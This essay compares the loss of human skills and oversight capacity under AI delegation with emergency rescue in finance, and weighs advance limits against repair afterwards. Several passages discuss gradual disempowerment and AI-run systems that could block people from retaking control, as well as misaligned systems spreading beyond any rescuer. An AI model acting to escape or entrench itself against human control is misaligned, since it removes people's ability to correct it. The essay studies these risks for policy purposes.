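# Irreversible loss of human capacity and the lack of a last-resort rescue

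## How emergency rescue works in finance, and what it requires

Human capacity here means what people and institutions can do without artificial intelligence (AI), including judging and correcting what AI does. They can lose this capacity when they hand work to AI. A clinic or a tax office may let it shrink for years without noticing any harm, as long as its systems run. The harm appears when the systems fail or go wrong and the people who once did the work have retired, leaving staff who never learned it.

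Finance has long experience of sudden failure and a well-tested response to it. When banks cannot pay, a last-resort backstop steps in. A backstop is a body outside the failing system that can supply what is missing fast enough to stop the failure, as a central bank supplies cash. This is ex post rescue, which means acting after harm has begun. The alternative is an ex ante limit, a rule that applies before harm occurs, such as a cap on what an institution may delegate to AI. How strict such limits should be depends a good deal on whether anyone could mount a rescue if delegation went wrong. Some people would limit delegation early, some would adapt and repair later, and some would keep a trained human reserve, but all of them are guessing about whether a rescue would be possible.

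### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time, and lends most of the money out for years. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and has made loans that will pay 88 next year. Its assets come to 108, so it can repay all its depositors if they wait until then. But a buyer who has to take over the loans today and knows little about the borrowers will pay only 48 for them.

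In an ordinary year, the depositors who need money withdraw 20. The bank pays them from its cash, and the 88 that its loans pay next year covers the remaining 80. If nervous depositors withdraw another 10, the bank must raise it by selling loans that would have paid about 18 next year. Its remaining loans will then pay slightly less than the 70 it owes the depositors who stayed. Each further withdrawal leaves less for those who wait, so a depositor who sees a queue does best to join it. If everybody joins, the bank has only 68 to pay out, 20 from its cash and 48 from selling all its loans. Depositors at the front of the queue are paid in full, and those with the last 32 of claims get nothing.

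Diamond and Dybvig (1983) formalized this reasoning in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. In their model, each unit invested returns R, which is more than 1, if left for two periods, but only 1 if withdrawn after one. After one period, some depositors discover that they need their money at once, and nobody else can observe who they are. The bank insures depositors against this risk by promising r, which is also more than 1, for each unit withdrawn early. If only the people in need withdraw early, this arrangement shares risk better than depositors could on their own. If everyone does, the bank can raise only 1 for each r it promised, so it can pay only a fraction 1/r of its depositors. With r at 1.25, one depositor in five gets nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria because in each, nobody gains by acting differently if the others don't change what they do. Promising exactly 1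 would rule out runs, but then depositors would do no better than if they held the investments themselves.

A bank run can start for reasons unrelated to the quality of the bank's loans. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, and even sunspots. The run still does real damage, because a bank that needs cash calls in its loans, and businesses then abandon projects that would have paid off.

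### Lending freely and promising to pay

A central bank can stop the run in the example by lending the bank 80 against its loans. With its own 20, the bank then has enough to pay every depositor and doesn't have to sell its loans for 48. Next year the loans bring in 88. The bank repays 84, which is the 80 plus interest at, say, 5 per cent, and has 4 left over. The central bank runs little risk because it lends against what the loans will eventually pay rather than their price in the panic.

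Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873) sets out the classic rule for emergency lending. The central bank should charge a very high interest rate, so that people who are merely nervous don't borrow and its reserve lasts. At that rate, it should lend as much as the public asks for against all good banking securities, meaning those that lenders accept in ordinary times. Bagehot warned that refusing even one applicant with good security would spread alarm through the whole market within half an hour.

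Bagehot drew the rule partly from the Bank of England's mistakes. In the panic of 1825, the Bank first tried to protect a small reserve by lending as little as possible, and the politician William Huskisson thought the country was within a day of barter. The Bank then lent against almost every kind of security it could find, and Bagehot credits this with ending the panic.

Banks can defend themselves by stopping payouts once withdrawals pass a set level. Diamond and Dybvig show that this works well if the bank knows how many people will need cash in a normal year, but otherwise it may shut out people who do need it. Deposit insurance avoids this problem because the insurer promises each depositor the full amount whatever the others do, which removes the reason to queue. A government can make that promise credible because it can tax or create money, while a private insurer has only its reserves.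 If depositors believe the promise, the government may never have to pay. In the worked example, a trusted guarantee of 100 costs nothing, because only 20 is withdrawn, 80 stays, and the loans pay 88 on time. Humphrey makes a similar point about central banks in an account of the classical lender of last resort. Ideally, just announcing that they will lend should calm a panic before they have lent anything.

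Both tools become harder to use when the assets are risky. Diamond and Dybvig built their main results on riskless assets, and they warned that banks expecting a bailout have reason to take bigger risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *History as an antidote to misunderstandings about the lender of last resort*, Calomiris (2016) calls it a common error to think that lending against good collateral will always be enough.

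### The rescues of 2008 and 2023

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. In the next six weeks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, doubled its balance sheet to about $2 trillion, according to a history of the crisis by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Weinberg's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown* gives peaks of $493 billion for auctioned loans to banks and $586 billion for dollars supplied to foreign central banks to lend on. The part of the lending that relied on emergency powers peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve: Emergency Lending* (2020). Borrowers repaid all of that part with interest, and the Federal Reserve made more than $30 billion on it.

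A government guarantee helped stop a run on money market funds in the same weeks. These funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat their shares, normally worth $1 each, much like bank deposits. When losses on Lehman's debt pushed one large fund below $1, investors pulled a record $120 billion out of such funds in a week. On 19 September the US Treasury promised to stand behind more than $3.5 trillion of fund assets, and the outflow soon stopped, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. When the programme ended a year later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) reported that it had lost nothing and earned about $1.2 billion in fees. The Federal Reserve also supported the funds by opening a facility to finance purchases of their assets on the day the Treasury announced the guarantee. The facility peaked at $152 billion, according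 to Weinberg.

In 2008 Congress also raised the insured amount per account from $100,000 to $250,000 (Rhee and Metrick, 2015, *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises B*). Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, relied heavily on deposits above that limit and had bet wrongly on interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure, the bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities and needed capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day the state regulator closed the bank.

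Two days later, a Sunday, the authorities announced in *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023) that every depositor would have access to all of their money on Monday morning. The Federal Reserve also began offering banks loans of up to a year against the face value of their bonds, even where their market price was far lower. This is the same operation as lending 80 against loans that would fetch 48. Total Federal Reserve loans rose by $303 billion in one week, to $318 billion, according to its *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances* (2023). Of that total, $153 billion went through the discount window, its standing facility for banks that need cash quickly, $143 billion went to the temporary banks that the FDIC had set up to take over the failed ones, and $12 billion came from the new programme. Axios' *Good news in the Fed balance sheet* (2023) reported that emergency lending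 to banks barely changed the following week, and that the discount window loans had gone to banks that regulators viewed as healthy.

The rescue protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but the bank did not survive. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the loss from protecting uninsured depositors there and at Signature Bank, which failed at about the same time, at $16.7 billion as of September 2025. Other banks are paying for it through a special levy. Stopping a run also doesn't repair the economy, which may stay poorer for years after a banking crisis.

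### Four conditions for rescue

The theory and the two episodes suggest four conditions that let financial rescue work, though none of the economists above sets out this list.

The rescuer has to be able to create the missing item immediately. Modern central banks meet this condition almost perfectly, because they create the money they lend. The Bank of England did not meet it in 1866. By Bagehot's account, it had £5.8 million in reserve when the discount house Overend and Gurney collapsed, lent £13 million in the next few days, and ran out, so the government had to help.

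The failing institution's underlying assets must also be intact. In the worked example, the borrowers keep earning and repaying throughout the run, so the bank needs only time. If the loans had gone bad, a central bank loan would only have postponed the loss. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes the Federal Reserve as equipped for liquidity problems (too little cash) but not for solvency problems (debts larger than assets). Many firms had both in 2008, so Congress authorised $700 billion of public money on 3 October, of which about $245 billion went into the capital of financial institutions.

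The rescuer needs to be outside the group in trouble. In *Macroprudential Regulation Versus Mopping Up After the Crash*, Jeanne and Korinek (2013) explain why with a model in which all borrowers run short at the same time. Moving money among them does not relax anyone's constraint, so help has to come from elsewhere in the economy. A bailout fund that borrowers pay into beforehand does not solve the problem either, because they respond by borrowing more. The paper's wider argument is about how best to combine borrowing limits with rescue.

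Finally, someone has to be able to recognize when a rescue is needed. The U.S. Treasury set a numerical trigger for its guarantee of money market funds, a share value below $0.995. A queue of depositors is nearly as clear a signal. The signs were less clear in the years before Silicon Valley Bank's run. The authorities responded to the run within a weekend, but they had taken more than two years to act on the problems that led to it. According to the Federal Reserve's review, examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they had finished downgrading it.

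These conditions probably make rescue quicker and cheaper without being strictly necessary. Congress found a way to help insolvent institutions in 2008, but it did not authorise the money until eighteen days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and taxpayers carried risks that a central bank lending on good security would have avoided.

### What people lose, and what they needed it for

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people used to learn it. Medical educators use both terms, and the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) adds "mis-skilling", learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools. A surgeon who is out of practice has a skill to recover, but a trainee who never operated has to learn from the beginning and needs someone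 to teach them. Much of what a trainee needs is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and have never fully written down. For example, an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse may be unable to explain how they know. Manuals preserve little of this knowledge once the experienced nurses have gone.

Other losses happen at the level of institutions. Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes institutions and incentives, even when no single system is faulty or misused. A broad version is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could follow from present trends and incentives, without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic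 AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe that no single actor or event fully explains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If these scenarios are even roughly right, the process has no clear threshold comparable to a share price falling below $0.995.

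Human capacity also serves three purposes. It can be a spare, as when nurses sort emergency patients by hand because the hospital's AI system is down. It can be a check, as when a radiologist reads a scan independently and finds a tumour that the software missed while running normally. And it can be leverage, the influence that people keep because others need their work. Dockers who can close a port by striking have some influence over how its owners treat them, but they lose it once machines can load the ships.

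A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. A small, well-drilled reserve could be an adequate backup for a power grid, but it gives most workers no leverage, since nobody depends on them from day to day. Practicing the manual method may not produce good checkers if the AI now does things that method never could. A law that requires a human signature on every decision might preserve some formal influence, but the person signing may no longer know enough to refuse.

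### Degrees of irreversibility

People call a loss "irreversible" when it is slow, expensive or impossible to reverse. A hospital that has lost its experienced surgeons can train new ones, but no amount of money will make a first-year trainee competent by next month. A firm might be able to get its retired engineers back within weeks by tripling their pay, but decide that this is too expensive. Diamond and Dybvig use the word in this weaker sense when they call long-term investments "somewhat irreversible", since an investor who withdraws early recovers the stake but loses the return. A loss is impossible to reverse when no amount of time or money will undo it, as when the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies. Loss of control over an AI-run system could also be impossible to reverse, if whoever or whatever controls the system can block every attempt to take it back.

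Whether a last-resort rescue can work depends on how long the repair takes compared with how long people can manage without the missing capacity. A lender that needed a year to produce cash would have been useless to the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank. But a skill may take a generation to disappear, and if the failure that follows also unfolds over many years, a ten-year retraining programme might still be soon enough.

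## The case for limits in advance because lost capacity has no rescuer

A central bank can wait until depositors are queuing, because it can create the cash they want the same day. Nobody can create an experienced surgeon or tax inspector in a day. People who want limits on AI before any harm appears rely on this difference, and their argument has five steps:

1. Using AI erodes people's capacity to do the same work and to judge it.
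2. The erosion is gradual, and each step pays for whoever takes it.
3. Nobody can issue the lost capacity on demand.
4. The people and institutions that would have to repair the loss have lost capacity as well.
5. Protection therefore has to come before the loss.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that those who would repair the loss are weakened too, because a government that was still competent might be able to rebuild the skills in time.

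### Why each step of delegation pays

Some studies find that skills fade with AI use. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists whose rate of detecting precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they had got used to AI assistance. The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect. But older tools did not always have this effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and it treats the effect of generative AI as an open question.

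Even people who foresee the loss may choose it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose skill S changes according to

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here u is how intensively the worker uses AI, from 0 to 1, S̄ is the worker's full potential, and κ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. Someone who spends half their time using AI ends up with half their potential skill. If the tool helps novices and veterans equally, output is S + αu − γu², where α is the tool's usefulness and γ reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first.

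Suppose a worker produces 1 without AI, α and γ are 1, and κ is 0.3 a year. A decision-maker who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year does best to set u at 0.125. Output jumps to 1.11, then declines as skill fades, falling below 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. The decision-maker foresees this decline but still gains overall, because the higher output comes first and the later losses are discounted more heavily.

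Managers often look less far ahead. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on the same model, uses a discount rate of 33 per cent for a manager who is evaluated over three years. In the example, that manager would set u at 0.26. Output would start at 1.19, fall below 1 after about four and a half years, well after the evaluation, and settle at 0.93.

In this model, workers who stop using AI regain skill towards their full potential, so the loss isn't permanent. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) gives a reason why people might not stop. In the paper's own model, people copy their more successful peers, and those who rely on AI lose the skill they would need to work without it. A temporary rise in AI's benefit, caused for example by a period of low prices, can leave a whole population relying on AI after the benefit has returned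 to its old level.

### No lender of last resort for skills

Some of the rules that regulators wrote for banks after 2008 deal with risks that build up across many banks at once. A supervisor can miss these risks by examining each bank separately, and Mehta (2026) thinks AI oversight has the same gap. Mehta's paper, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international standard for bank regulation, into rules for the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies.

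| Basel III mechanism | Mehta's counterpart for AI | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffers that grow with risk | Safety buffers that grow with risk | Riskier systems get more testing and independent audit |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for systemically important AI developers | The heaviest burden falls on developers whose failure would affect the whole sector |
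| Counter-cyclical buffers | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge | Developers have less reason to race |
| Public disclosure by banks | Disclosure of computing power, safety results and incidents | Outsiders can scrutinise developers |
| "Living wills" for winding up a bank | Plans for retiring a system or shutting it down in an emergency | Hidden dependencies come to light before a crisis |
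| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit with its own AI experts | Regulators can check developers' claims themselves |

The size of a safety buffer depends partly on how much damage a system could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend, which is called misalignment. Mehta estimates this by multiplying the computing power used to train the system by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A system trained with 100 units of computing power, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.2, scores 10. If its developer connects it to more software and its reach rises to 0.6, the score triples, and the developer must do more testing, run more audits or slow the rollout. The buffer also grows if experts have spent few hours trying to break the system, or if the system does not consistently behave safely under pressure.

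None of the six mechanisms works like an emergency loan. Mehta points out that central banks can put large amounts of cash into the financial system if bank buffers fail, but that nobody has an equivalent tool if a misaligned system spreads. The preventive rules therefore matter more here than in finance.

Mehta describes a harm that nobody can stop. A loss of skill is a shortage of something useful, so Mehta's point applies to it only if three conditions hold. The skill must be gone, not just hard to recover. It must also be unavailable elsewhere. A hospital whose surgeons are out of practice can borrow surgeons from the next city, unless every hospital handed over the same operations at about the same time. Finally, training replacements must take longer than people can wait.

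The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that firms are already depleting the shared supply of expertise. It cites US payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 16 per cent in relative terms, while employment of older workers there held steady. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but will be short of seniors in 15 years as a result. If a whole industry does the same, no firm can recruit seniors from another. So far the data show a fall in hiring, not a shortage of expertise, and firms could still hire more juniors.

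AI might also make training faster. Brookings accepts that a patient AI tutor could work well, but argues that students mostly use AI to get answers. Its evidence is one professor's experience with their students.

A single hospital or firm that loses human capacity usually has a rescuer. Mehta's point extends most convincingly to skills that many institutions give up together and that take years to teach.

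### When the repairers have lost capacity too

A bank run does not weaken a central bank's power to create money, but overseeing AI may weaken people's ability to oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users repeatedly have to approve the next steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little direction. After enough routine requests, they stop paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they get worse at spotting mistakes. If developers then train new systems on this careless feedback, they may build the weakness into those systems. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, and research on AI agents is only beginning.

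In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but the paper suggests that the influence they have without trying may matter more. For example, firms make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that people could no longer sustain.

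Governments have needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI profits to be similarly free to ignore their citizens.

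"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because each attempt at repair would rely on something that is itself weakening. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer need their taxes, so they would have little power to object if it cut the payments. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money to influence policy and public opinion. Revolt has been people's last resort, but a state with AI-run surveillance and security forces might stop protests before they grew. The economy could also be booming and public services improving, which would hide the need for a rescue.

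*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how regaining influence could become harder, but it can't show that it would become impossible. In two of its own examples, South Korea and Taiwan, people regained influence when their countries became democracies after two generations of autocracy. But the paper attributes those transitions largely to the states' need for educated citizens, which AI might remove.

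### How fast the loss might happen

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how quickly this capacity could be lost. Sahoo imagines governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, to allocate resources. In this scenario, dramatic crises crowd out long-term planning, officials delegate more to keep up, and their ability to challenge the AI's recommendations fades. In the simulation, this ability falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Measures such as registers for contesting AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo thinks such measures can only delay the loss, because people need that same ability to use them.

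The central equation is simple. In words:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If officials delegate everything and practise nothing, capacity shrinks by 17 per cent a year. It halves in less than four years, and about 6 per cent of the original capacity is left after fifteen years.

Both rates are assumptions. Sahoo chose 0.08 after surveying research on outsourcing, prison privatisation, defence contracting and people who work with AI, and 0.09 after surveying research on fading skills and institutional memory. Nobody measured either rate in an institution run by AI. Higher rates bring the point of no return forward to 8 to 12 years, and lower ones delay it to 40 to 50 years. The paper also gives no value for the threshold, although the dates depend on it. In the example above, capacity would fall below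 a threshold of 50 per cent in the fourth year and below one of 6 per cent after about fifteen years.

A deeper problem is that the equation never lets capacity grow. Even if officials delegate nothing and practise constantly, capacity only stays constant. We therefore can't use the simulation to learn whether institutions could recover, because Sahoo ruled recovery out when writing the equation. Yet the paper describes capacity recovering under its full set of reforms, which the printed equation cannot produce.

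Sahoo also looks for the pattern in the US federal budget. By the paper's count, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never returned to its level before the financial crisis. The paper gives these sums as about 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right for a budget of several trillion dollars. Even accurate figures would show only that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, not that delegating to AI destroys their competence. The simulation helps show how the feedback might work, but its dates deserve little confidence.

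### What the proposed limits would protect

The proposed limits differ in whether they protect human capacity as a spare, as a check or as leverage.

Reserving certain decisions for people mainly protects their leverage, because an institution can't act without them. Sahoo would require human deliberation on the most consequential government choices, partly to keep officials in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests limiting AI's autonomy in specific domains and restricting its right to own assets or take part in markets. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law to help decide which decisions to reserve, since legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that have more expertise than their supervisors and may drift from their original goals. Officials who make reserved decisions can also serve as a check on AI and a backup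 for it, but only for that kind of decision. For example, a finance minister who must personally approve the budget may still depend on AI for every figure in it.

Protected budgets pay for backups and checks, such as engineers who can run a power grid by hand or analysts who can test an official forecast. Sahoo would let only a supermajority change the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, so that a crisis couldn't drain them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues and using some of the money to subsidise human work in key sectors. The subsidies would give workers little leverage, since they would depend on whoever approves the subsidies.

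Staged delegation gives AI more authority as it proves reliable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would require only a standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to undo. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access for one task at a time, with human approval where appropriate, and would lose it automatically if its reputation dropped suddenly. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, sorts tasks into tiers and reserves some for people so that they stay competent. Employers can also give trainees access to AI in stages, which helps prevent never-skilling.

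Giving an AI authority in stages mainly protects human checking, because the AI gets more authority only after someone has verified its earlier work. But in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. A very reliable system could therefore end up unsupervised, and its former supervisors would no longer practice checking its work. To keep people checking, the stages would need an upper limit on authority that good performance alone could not raise.

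Mehta's safety buffers also protect the check, but mostly at AI developers. They require expert testing and independent audits, so somebody has to keep employing the experts. They do nothing to protect a nurse's ability to work without AI or a dockworker's bargaining power.

Rules that mandate human oversight also aim to keep a human check on AI systems, and they give the overseer some formal power. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret, override and reverse what those systems do. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at each decision. They would add deliberate pauses at important moments, staff rotation, training in how to recognise fatigue, and regular work that maintains the overseers' own skills.

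The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make a harsher proposal. According to an MIT summary, they favour a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

### Competition, evasion and lost benefits

Limits cost money, and whoever adopts them may lose to a rival who doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises this objection to its own proposals. Firms that keep strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and states that rely on people for defence or administration could fall behind those that rely on AI.

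Within one country, law can solve much of this problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) expects law to become a key way to preserve human participation under competitive pressure. If every hospital has to keep its surgeons in practice, no hospital loses business by doing so. Some firms may also have their own reasons to keep people in practice. In the model by Singh and colleagues, workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so a firm that can't outbid its rivals on pay may attract staff by leaving them more of the work. But this incentive is strongest for workers who are already skilled, and the beginners who most need the practice may get less of it.

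No law binds rival states in the same way. Mehta hopes that the United States, the European Union and a third major jurisdiction could agree on baseline standards and use export controls to discourage others from staying out. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. This is a serious objection to limits meant to protect people's leverage, which lasts only if the economy as a whole still needs them. It is weaker against limits that preserve human capacity as a backup or a check, since a country can employ enough engineers to run its own power grid whatever its rivals do.

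Firms may also comply only on paper. A company could keep a human signature on every decision but expect the signer to approve everything. Inspectors would struggle to notice because, as Brookings points out, a memo that a junior analyst wrote with heavy AI help looks just like one written without it.

Banks have gamed their rules too, by choosing flattering assumptions when they calculate their own risks. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank must use at least 72.5 per cent of the standard formula's figure, even if its own model gives a lower one. Mehta proposes similar defences for AI, including standard scoring tables, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. These should work best for things an auditor can count, such as computing power, testing hours and budgets. To check whether people have kept their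 judgement, an auditor probably has to test them without the AI.

Strict limits would also rule out some uses of AI that are beneficial in the long run. In the worked example, suppose the tool is 50% more useful, so that α is 1.5, and the patient decision-maker chooses how much to use it. Skill falls to about 0.63, but output settles at about 1.05, higher than it would be without AI. Banning this tool would preserve the worker's skill but permanently lower their output.

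Sahoo accepts such waste to keep people able to govern. Mehta would reduce it by applying the rules mainly to the largest developers and relaxing them when progress slows. Limits also have what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The example assumes that the AI always works. When it fails, the worker produces 0.63, while one who had never used it would produce 1. On average the tool is still worth having unless it fails more than about a ninth of the time, so the risk of failure alone would rarely justify a ban in ordinary office work. The case for limits is stronger in a power grid or an intensive care unit, where averages are a poor guide because a single failure can kill people. Narrow limits may also be easier to enforce, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to try harder to get around rules that cost them more.

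## The case for adapting and repairing afterwards

Limiting delegation to AI in advance requires choosing which skills and institutions to protect, years before knowing which ones people will need. Those who favor adapting afterwards doubt that anyone can choose well. They would let people use AI widely, watch for harm, and invest in the general ability to respond to it.

### Anticipation and resilience

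The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, which tries to prevent specific harms before they occur, with resilience, which means coping with harms once they appear and learning from them. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains what each requires. To anticipate a danger, regulators must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. Resilience requires resources useful for many different problems, such as wealth, knowledge, good communications and capable organisations.

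Suppose 100 skills are fading, AI failures over the next 20 years will create an urgent need for five of them, and a government can afford to preserve 20. If it has no idea which five will matter, it will on average preserve only one of them. If it spends the money on flexible training colleges instead, it might rebuild all five, but perhaps two years after people need them. The colleges are the better investment if the country can manage without the skills for those two years, but otherwise even one preserved skill may be worth more. A government that can guess the right five should preserve them.

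Wildavsky also thought that people learn to cope with danger by making small mistakes and correcting them, so a rule that forbids any trial not guaranteed to be safe also stops them learning. Precautions can also increase danger. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book, gives the example of needless safety measures that raise air fares and lead more people to drive. A ban on diagnostic AI might similarly preserve doctors' skills but harm patients whose tumours the AI would have found.

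Part of Wildavsky's evidence is that richer societies survive disasters better. In a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he compares a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed far more. But Los Angeles also had stricter building codes, which are limits set in advance. In *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, Rothenberg (1993) examined Wildavsky's claims about wealth and markets and doubted that less regulation would make people safer.

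According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky did accept anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had earlier written, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, that a society in which the slightest error could cause catastrophe would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". They added that the list of imaginable disasters is endless, and that a society could exhaust itself preparing for all of them. Short thinks Wildavsky gave too little weight to irreversible harm, because environmental damage, for example, may pass a threshold beyond which no amount of economic growth can repair it.

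Some losses of human capacity seem to meet Wildavsky's test for anticipation. Airlines can predict that pilots who never fly by hand will get worse at it, and they know that regular practice helps. Predicting which public institutions will matter most in 2045 is much harder, so resilience is more attractive in that case. But resilience relies on knowledge and capable organisations, which widespread delegation could deplete. A country that wants to be resilient therefore has a reason to protect some human capacity in advance, even if it can't predict what it will need that capacity for.

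### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. AI may gain new abilities quickly, but organisations need time to build products around them, redesign jobs and change their rules. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforces around it. If AI spreads as slowly, societies will have decades to notice what they are losing. Individual workers may have much less time, since an early adopter's skills can fade before most of the economy changes.

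Narayanan and Kapoor's concept of resilience includes a good deal of preparation. They would fund research on AI risks, bring more technical experts into government, require reports of harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also encourage competition among AI suppliers and spread oversight across several regulators. Few of these measures restrict what people may delegate to AI.

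They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, such as specifying tasks, auditing systems and stepping in when something goes wrong. They think market forces will drive this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. If they are right, many people will keep their ability to check AI by doing their jobs. But firms have this incentive to prevent only the errors that they notice and have to pay for. Narayanan described a worse possibility in an interview, *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Workers might end up monitoring systems that do most of the thinking, and take the blame for failures that they had no real power to prevent.

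The original essay recommended resilience mainly against catastrophes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, also recommended it against slower and more diffuse harms, because a technology's social effects are so hard to foresee. Most observers had not expected chatbots to feed some users' delusions, and many had thought AI manipulation of elections was imminent, but it had not happened by then. In the 2026 interview, Narayanan said of the harms that AI has already done that "even those can be reversed", but he offered no evidence about lost skills in particular.

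The journalist Thompson concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not normal, because some of its abilities surprise even its developers, and that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that such restrictions would provide a few months' delay at most, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best ones. Their argument is strong for cyberattacks and other misuse, which are their main subject, but much weaker for delegation, because a health ministry can require surgeons to perform some operations without AI no matter how many models are available online.

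In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede a serious problem with their own position. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all of these. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), rejects the idea that AI is just a new tool but says the policy advice may still be right. It warns that limits would slow down a country's defences while its adversaries kept improving their attacks.

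### Skills that nobody needs any more

Many skills have disappeared without much harm. Autor (2024), a labour economist, mentions farriery (shoeing horses), typesetting and spell-checking, and points out that well-paid jobs such as oncologist and software engineer did not exist until new technologies or social changes created a need for them. In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people have long depended on one another's knowledge. Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and many others. Sailors moved from reading the stars to using sextants, and then to satellite navigation. Appiah adds that some losses make new abilities possible, as the shift to writing did for law and science.

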